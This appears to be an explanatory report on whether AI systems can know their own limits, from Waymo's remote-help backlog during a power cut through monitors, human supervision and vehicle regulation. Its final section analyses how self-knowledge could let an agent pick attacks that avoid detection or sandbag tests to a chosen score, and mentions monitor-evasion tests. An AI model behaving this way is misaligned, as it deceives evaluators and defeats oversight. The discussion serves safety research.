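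Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different account. It says that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their reading before they went ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

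Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors in March 2026 that the cars had few problems early in the power cut, when they mostly treated dark junctions as four-way stops and drove on, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the evening went on and the cars met more dark junctions, they made more and more requests for confirmation.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 cars were stuck for two minutes or longer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 that someone had to retrieve by hand, while Waymo counted 62. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over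 past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. In January, before the city published these details, Waymo told the state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed responders, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

A queue can fail suddenly when demand exceeds its capacity. Waymo said in March that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, but it didn't disclose how many were on duty that evening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 were available and each check took a minute, so they could answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars would rarely wait long. At 25, the queue would grow by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the next car to request a check would wait 15 minutes.

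The best decision depends on the length of the wait as well as the car's confidence. Suppose each minute of waiting lowers the value of asking by 0.1, so that a two-minute wait lowers it by 0.2, as in the original calculation. For a car that is 95% sure, driving on has an expected value of 0.5, so it should ask if the wait is under five minutes and drive on if it is longer. At 15 minutes, asking is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than driving on or parking out of the way, but a car with a fixed rule for asking would still join the queue.

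Even if a car took its own wait into account before asking for help, it would still ignore the delay it causes others. With 20 operators, each request adds three seconds to the wait of every car behind it. If 300 more cars join before the queue clears, one precautionary question adds 15 minutes to their combined wait, and the waiting car also blocks traffic. A small team can usually serve a large fleet because different cars' needs for help are largely unrelated, but during the power cut, thousands of dark signals led hundreds of cars to ask for help at the same time.

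A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can fail for a fleet. One car that pauses at a junction delays a few drivers, but hundreds of paused cars block one another and anyone who might come to move them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

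Smith suggested other possible causes, including poor management of the queue and cars rejecting the advice. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that there were too many requests, but without staffing figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of operators and how much from how Waymo assigned their work.

Waymo said that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is good evidence about how its cars behave at dark signals in general. It also doesn't show that the checks were needless, because some of the cars may have crossed only after an operator confirmed their reading, and those that asked for confirmation may have faced the hardest junctions.

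Eventually Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. Parking was a better fallback than stopping in a lane, because a parked car can wait without blocking an ambulance. Smith argues that safety standards should require a similar fallback. Under the industry's definitions, a level 4 car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. Smith would arguably put a car that pauses in moving traffic at level 3, where the system depends on a person to take over.

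Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This shared information replaces hundreds of separate requests for operators to confirm much the same fact. Waymo also said that it had improved its staffing for emergencies, and a state law required it from July 2026 to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

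The new information helps with only one common cause of doubt. KQED reported another traffic breakdown involving Waymo's cars on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then called for tighter state rules. Smith had warned of a harder case, in which a power cut also takes down the wireless network. The cars could then not ask for help or receive news of the outage, so each would have to find a safe place to stop by itself.

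## Whether limited self-knowledge rules out safe action

The traffic jams in San Francisco ended only after people at Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to park. A car without that help would have had to notice for itself that it could no longer cope. Current systems are poor at this, which suggests an argument that they can't act safely in a changing world:

1. Conditions will change in ways that a system's designers did not foresee.
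2. Safe action then requires the system to notice that its competence has run out.
3. Current systems notice this unreliably.

If all three premises are true, nobody can rely on current systems to act safely when conditions change.

Public streets will certainly go on producing surprises, and the experiments on unfamiliar images, unanswerable questions and failing agents all support the claim about unreliability. But "unreliably" covers a wide range. Suppose one journey in 10,000 takes a car into conditions its designers did not foresee, the software fails to notice in 40% of those cases, and one in ten of these failures injures someone:

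Injuries per journey = 1/10,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 in a million

Whether that is safe depends on the alternative. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. If human drivers injured someone on ten journeys in a million, and the car had no other source of injuries, the car would be safer than human drivers despite missing 40% of the changes.

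The system also may not need to notice surprises itself. A second program or a person could do so instead, or the designers could keep the system away from most surprises.

### Metacognition as the missing part

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts with problems that calculation can't settle because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the process behind those outcomes keeps changing, or the situation is far outside anyone's experience.

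They argue that people manage such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, causal stories and formal calculations, suggest what to do. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones, by seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting suggestions and checking that the result is plausible. In their example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She has to recognise that she doesn't understand the case, find someone who might, and judge whether his knowledge applies to this patient.

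A driverless car would need the same abilities if someone were directing traffic at the dark junction. One rule requires the car to stop, and another requires it to follow a police officer's signals. The car has to find out whether the person is an officer, decide which rule takes priority, and reject the resulting plan if it would take the car into a cyclist's path.

Johnson and colleagues trace several weaknesses of AI to a lack of metacognitive abilities. A system that monitored its own strategies would reject wildly inconsistent ones, look for gaps in its training data and lower its confidence in new situations. They expect such a system to be safer too, because calibrated confidence would show where the greatest risks lie and an accurate self-model would help it anticipate failures. They extend the argument to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Any instruction leaves assumptions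 unstated, so a system that recognised it might have misunderstood could hold back from an action that some people would consider harmful.

This argument rests on an analogy with human wisdom, not an experiment, and under it almost any error counts as a metacognitive failure if a wiser system would have caught it. Yet some errors have simpler remedies. Better monitoring might have prevented the crash in Tempe, but so might an object-level repair that let Uber's software keep an object's history when its label changed.

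### Whether present architectures can supply it

Johnson and colleagues suggest that more training might not be enough, partly because training usually rewards a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. A model can therefore learn to imitate wise decisions without learning how to reach them. They think developers might fix this by rewarding a model only when both its choice of strategy and its answer are right.

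Their other reason concerns the architecture. While a language model computes each token, information passes from earlier layers to later ones but not back. The model predicts the next token and does not explicitly plan ahead. They suggest that no amount of training may bring such a system to human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language will teach a squirrel to talk. They acknowledge, however, that models already do some planning, such as preparing a rhyme in a poem.

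The point about feedback is correct for a single token but much weaker for a whole response, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The output of the last layer therefore reaches the first one. A model can write that its plan assumes working traffic lights, process that sentence and change the plan. Text carries far less information than the hidden states, and reasoning models often express doubts that their answers don't reflect. But a prompt listing the situations that call for abstention reduced this mismatch without changing the architecture.

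Training has also produced some of these abilities. Gemma learned to report injected concepts without false alarms late in its training, again with the same architecture. Kadavath's models learned to predict their own success, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy at detecting AI-generated portraits. These results are evidence against the claim that current architectures can't support metacognition at all.

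These findings don't show that training can supply the kind of self-knowledge the safety argument needs, which has to work in unfamiliar conditions. When Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their accuracy, the models' confidence on unfamiliar subjects still followed the consistency of their answers. All eight recent models tested as household agents in November 2026 overestimated their progress. So current systems notice their limits unreliably, but the evidence doesn't show that this is unavoidable.

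Human-level metacognition may also be a lower standard than it sounds. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues to argue that models misjudge the strength of their evidence. Barkan and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that models predicted their own performance on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better. Both descriptions can be right, because most people are poorly calibrated too. Rather than an average person, a fair standard for a safety-critical system would be a pilot or a cardiologist whose job includes knowing when to hand over.

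None of these tests covers everything that Johnson and colleagues mean by wisdom. They are most interested in skills such as balancing people's interests and deferring to others' expertise, and they point out that existing tests mostly measure calibration on well-defined tasks. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions cannot confirm or refute their claim about those skills. They suggest giving models detailed social dilemmas and having experts score the reasoning.

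### A restricted operating domain

Designers can reduce the need for self-knowledge by limiting the conditions in which a system acts. Regulators call the conditions a system is meant for its operational design domain. According to the European Commission, this domain can be limited by weather, place, time of day and kind of road or traffic. As adopted in 2022, the Commission's regulation on automated vehicles covered only three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route between two points, and parking in a predefined facility.

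A narrow domain makes surprises rarer, because engineers can collect data on most of what happens there. It may also make the remaining surprises easier to detect. Engineers can work out how many training examples Garov and Chaudhuri's detector needs only if there is a limit on how widely familiar conditions vary, and a car that stays in one mapped district comes closer to meeting this requirement than one that can go anywhere. Waymo's record on real streets is less direct evidence. Its cars made thousands of uneventful crossings at dark signals in a city where the company had long experience, but we can't tell from this record how much was due to the narrow domain and how much to the quality of the software.

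The restriction works only while the car stays inside its domain, so something still has to detect the boundary. Limits on place and time are easy to check, because a satellite receiver and a clock can establish that the car is in the right district before midnight without measuring how well it is driving. Heavy rain is harder to detect because it impairs the cameras that have to recognise it.

Other limits are not listed anywhere. If the description of the domain doesn't mention the electricity supply, a car in a power cut is still formally within its domain. The Commission's definition of unreasonable risk compares vehicles only inside the domain, so it provides no standard for a car that has left the domain without detecting it.

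The car may also have to detect the edge of its domain in advance. DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, quotes a rule in the country's traffic code that an automated system must ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they probably won't hold for the whole manoeuvre. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 100 km/h will cover 278 metres in that time, which may be further than its cameras can see into the fog that will put it outside its domain.

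### A separate monitor with a simple fallback

Another approach is to let complex software drive while a simpler program checks it. If the check fails, a basic controller takes over and brings the car to a stop. The monitor doesn't need to understand the whole scene, because it can answer an easier question, such as whether the car could stop before reaching the nearest object in its path. At 50 km/h, with half a second's delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared:

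Stopping distance = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 23 metres

A monitor that brakes for anything solid within 23 metres doesn't need to recognise a delivery robot to brake for it. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the company's separate braking system avoided most of the collisions, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

Even partly shared blind spots weaken this protection considerably. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error at one junction in 10,000 and the monitor misses one error in 100. If their failures are independent, one junction in a million has an error that nothing catches. Now suppose a fifth of the software's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog on a camera that both of them use:

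Share of errors missed = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

Uncaught errors = 0.208 / 10,000, or about 21 in a million

If even a fifth of the errors have a shared cause, uncaught errors become about 21 times as common. Two programs are likely to share causes of error when both use machine learning. The models that failed tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* often failed for the same reason, and Kaddour's three models were nearly always optimistic about the same software tasks. A radar with a fixed braking rule is a better check on a neural network than a second neural network trained on the same images.

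The fallback has to be safe as well. The Commission defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A taxi stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on might meet that definition and still block an ambulance. Cruise's taxi did harm by pulling over, a manoeuvre its designers had intended as a safe response to a collision.

A monitor can also learn to predict when the main system will be wrong. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues describe a toolkit called Cognitive Shadow, which learns how human experts make decisions and then recommends its own. A second model, the meta-model, uses the features of each situation to estimate how likely the first model is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator can set a threshold on this scale. At 0.9, for example, the system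 could classify a ship by itself when the estimate is 0.95 but would have less autonomy when it is 0.6.

Schulze and colleagues tried Cognitive Shadow in simulated surveillance of Canadian Arctic waters. Human operators assessed ships and other contacts and assigned them threat levels while the software learned from their decisions. The planned measures include accuracy, missed contacts, detection of critical changes, time taken, and questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust. According to the paper's abstract, the work is ongoing, and the abstract gives no figure for how well the meta-model separates right recommendations from wrong ones. The trial therefore shows that people can use the design in a realistic task, but not yet that the warnings are good enough to be used to decide when the software should act alone.

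The first model also learns from human decisions, so being "right" presumably means agreeing with the operators. If they all misjudge a new smuggling tactic, the first model will learn their mistake and the meta-model will learn to treat it as correct. Both models also depend on the recorded features of the situation, so a ship that is unusual in a way nobody recorded will look ordinary to both. Testing for these problems would require scenarios unlike those in the training data, scored against what the ships were actually doing.

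### Human supervision

People can notice that something is wrong even when they can't classify it, so they are an attractive safeguard. They can watch the system continuously, approve particular decisions or step in when it requests help. EU rules for fully automated vehicles allow the last two. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, or tell the car to make a safe stop, but may not drive it.

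The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in 1983. Designers automate a task to reduce human error, but this can create new problems for the people who remain. In a 2023 article, Endsley extended the point to AI with five ironies, which the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* retells:

- AI is less intelligent than it seems, and has trouble with anything outside its training data.
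- The more advanced a system is, the harder it is for people to understand.
- People struggle to compensate for its limits, because those who only monitor a system tend to lose their situation awareness.
- The more capable AI becomes, the harder it is to recognise its remaining biases and faults.
- The more general AI becomes, the harder it is to judge when to trust it, since fluent text can mix facts with errors.

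Endsley also says that AI only recognises statistical patterns. That describes current models poorly, but her case against relying on supervision doesn't depend on it. Better AI makes the supervisor's job more difficult because people find it hardest to concentrate when a system is working well, and Uber's operator in Tempe is an extreme example.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and an attentive supervisor catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. If the developers cut the errors to ten and the supervisor still caught 80%, only two would get through. But a supervisor who now sees an error once in 1,000 decisions may catch only 20%, and then eight get through. The improved system is still safer than the old one, but four times as many errors get through as the developers would expect if they assumed that the supervisor's performance stayed the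 same.

Noticing a fault is also useless without knowing how to respond. Endsley mentions the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automatic system pushed each aircraft's nose down when it shouldn't have, and the pilots lacked adequate training in switching it off.

Some systems act too fast for anyone to supervise each decision. The National Academies committee says people overseeing such systems are not expected to step in before an error. They can switch the system off afterwards or change how it behaves, which limits how long the harm lasts but doesn't prevent the first mistake.

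A system that asked for help only when necessary would spare people from watching it constantly, but it would need to know when it needed help. Human supervision therefore can't fully replace self-knowledge, and the queue of Waymo's cars shows that even cautious requests can overwhelm the people who answer them. In 2022, the committee considered it an open question whether AI systems could use awareness of their own limits to improve handovers to people.

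### What the rules require

The United Nations has produced two sets of rules for automated driving with much the same technical content but different legal effects. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved both, but only one was fully in place in early December 2026.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries can turn into national law. Countries including China and the United States established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that this doesn't automatically change US law.

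UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. It is meant to bind the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

Both texts require manufacturers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, have a safe fallback, and manage handovers between the system and a person. Manufacturers must define the operating domain, test in simulation and on real roads, monitor their vehicles in use, and report serious safety problems.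 The draft that Sidley analysed in March contained general rules of behaviour, such as not causing a collision, but no numerical performance limits.

This approach relies mainly on the manufacturer's knowledge of the system and less on the system's knowledge of itself. It suits hazards that people can foresee, since regulators will check that the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". The argument about self-knowledge concerns conditions that nobody foresaw. Monitoring vehicles in use can reveal those, but only after at least one vehicle has encountered them.

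The EU's existing regulation deals more directly with the limits of a system's competence. The European Commission sets separate performance requirements for driving at the boundaries of the operating domain. Manufacturers must also explain how their design stays safe when conditions fall outside that domain, and what triggers a request for help from a remote operator.

The UN rules are likely to change too. A working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The unfinished parts include guidance on what a system should do outside its operating domain. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

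The EU AI Act takes a broader approach. Article 14 requires developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This addresses Endsley's concern, but knowing about the bias may not keep someone attentive through months of correct output.

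Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Neither article requires a system to estimate its own reliability, so a developer could comply by using outside safeguards alone.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. As adopted in 2024, the Act doesn't apply the two articles directly to road vehicles, but requires the Commission to take them into account when writing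 vehicle rules.

### The risk of better self-knowledge

An agent that knows its limits can avoid accidents, but it can also choose when to do harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed action can lead to detection. An agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker.

The driverless car that was right 73% of the time did best by never acting until it could tell which cases it was likely to get right. The same calculation applies to an agent that has a harmful aim and would be caught if it failed. If the agent got better at telling which attempts were likely to succeed, it could find some worth the risk that otherwise wouldn't be.

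Self-knowledge could also help a model hide its abilities by sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions but predicts that it can solve all of them, and it aims to score 50%. It deliberately fails half and tries the rest, but solves only 60% of those and scores 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. A model that could accurately predict its own performance could hit its target.

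Overconfidence is a weak defence against such behaviour because it protects others only when failure has serious consequences for the agent or its user. Someone who can easily make thousands of attempts without getting caught doesn't need to know which will succeed. An overconfident agent's failed attempts may also cause damage, and its mistakes harm ordinary users in the meantime.

Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful about the effects of wiser AI, partly because people with good metacognition tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good. They list the possible misuse of wiser AI as an open question. Metacognition and concern for others may occur together in people for reasons that don't apply to machines, and training a model only to predict its failures would not obviously make it more considerate.

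Developers can avoid part of the conflict by keeping the estimate outside the agent. A separate model like the one in Cognitive Shadow can warn the operator, but not the agent, that the agent will probably fail. This could help if the danger comes from the agent's goals, although an agent may still learn its limits from experience, as some of Barkan's models partly did when they took on contracts. It does not protect against an operator who intends harm.

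Withholding all training in self-knowledge might not keep models ignorant of what they can do, since the Claude models in Barkan's first experiment tended to predict their success better as their general ability rose. Barkan and colleagues recommend continuing to measure how well models predict their success, and suggest including tests in which a model tries to evade the systems that monitor it. Those tests would show whether the model can recognise which attempts are likely to succeed, which matters more for this risk than its average confidence.
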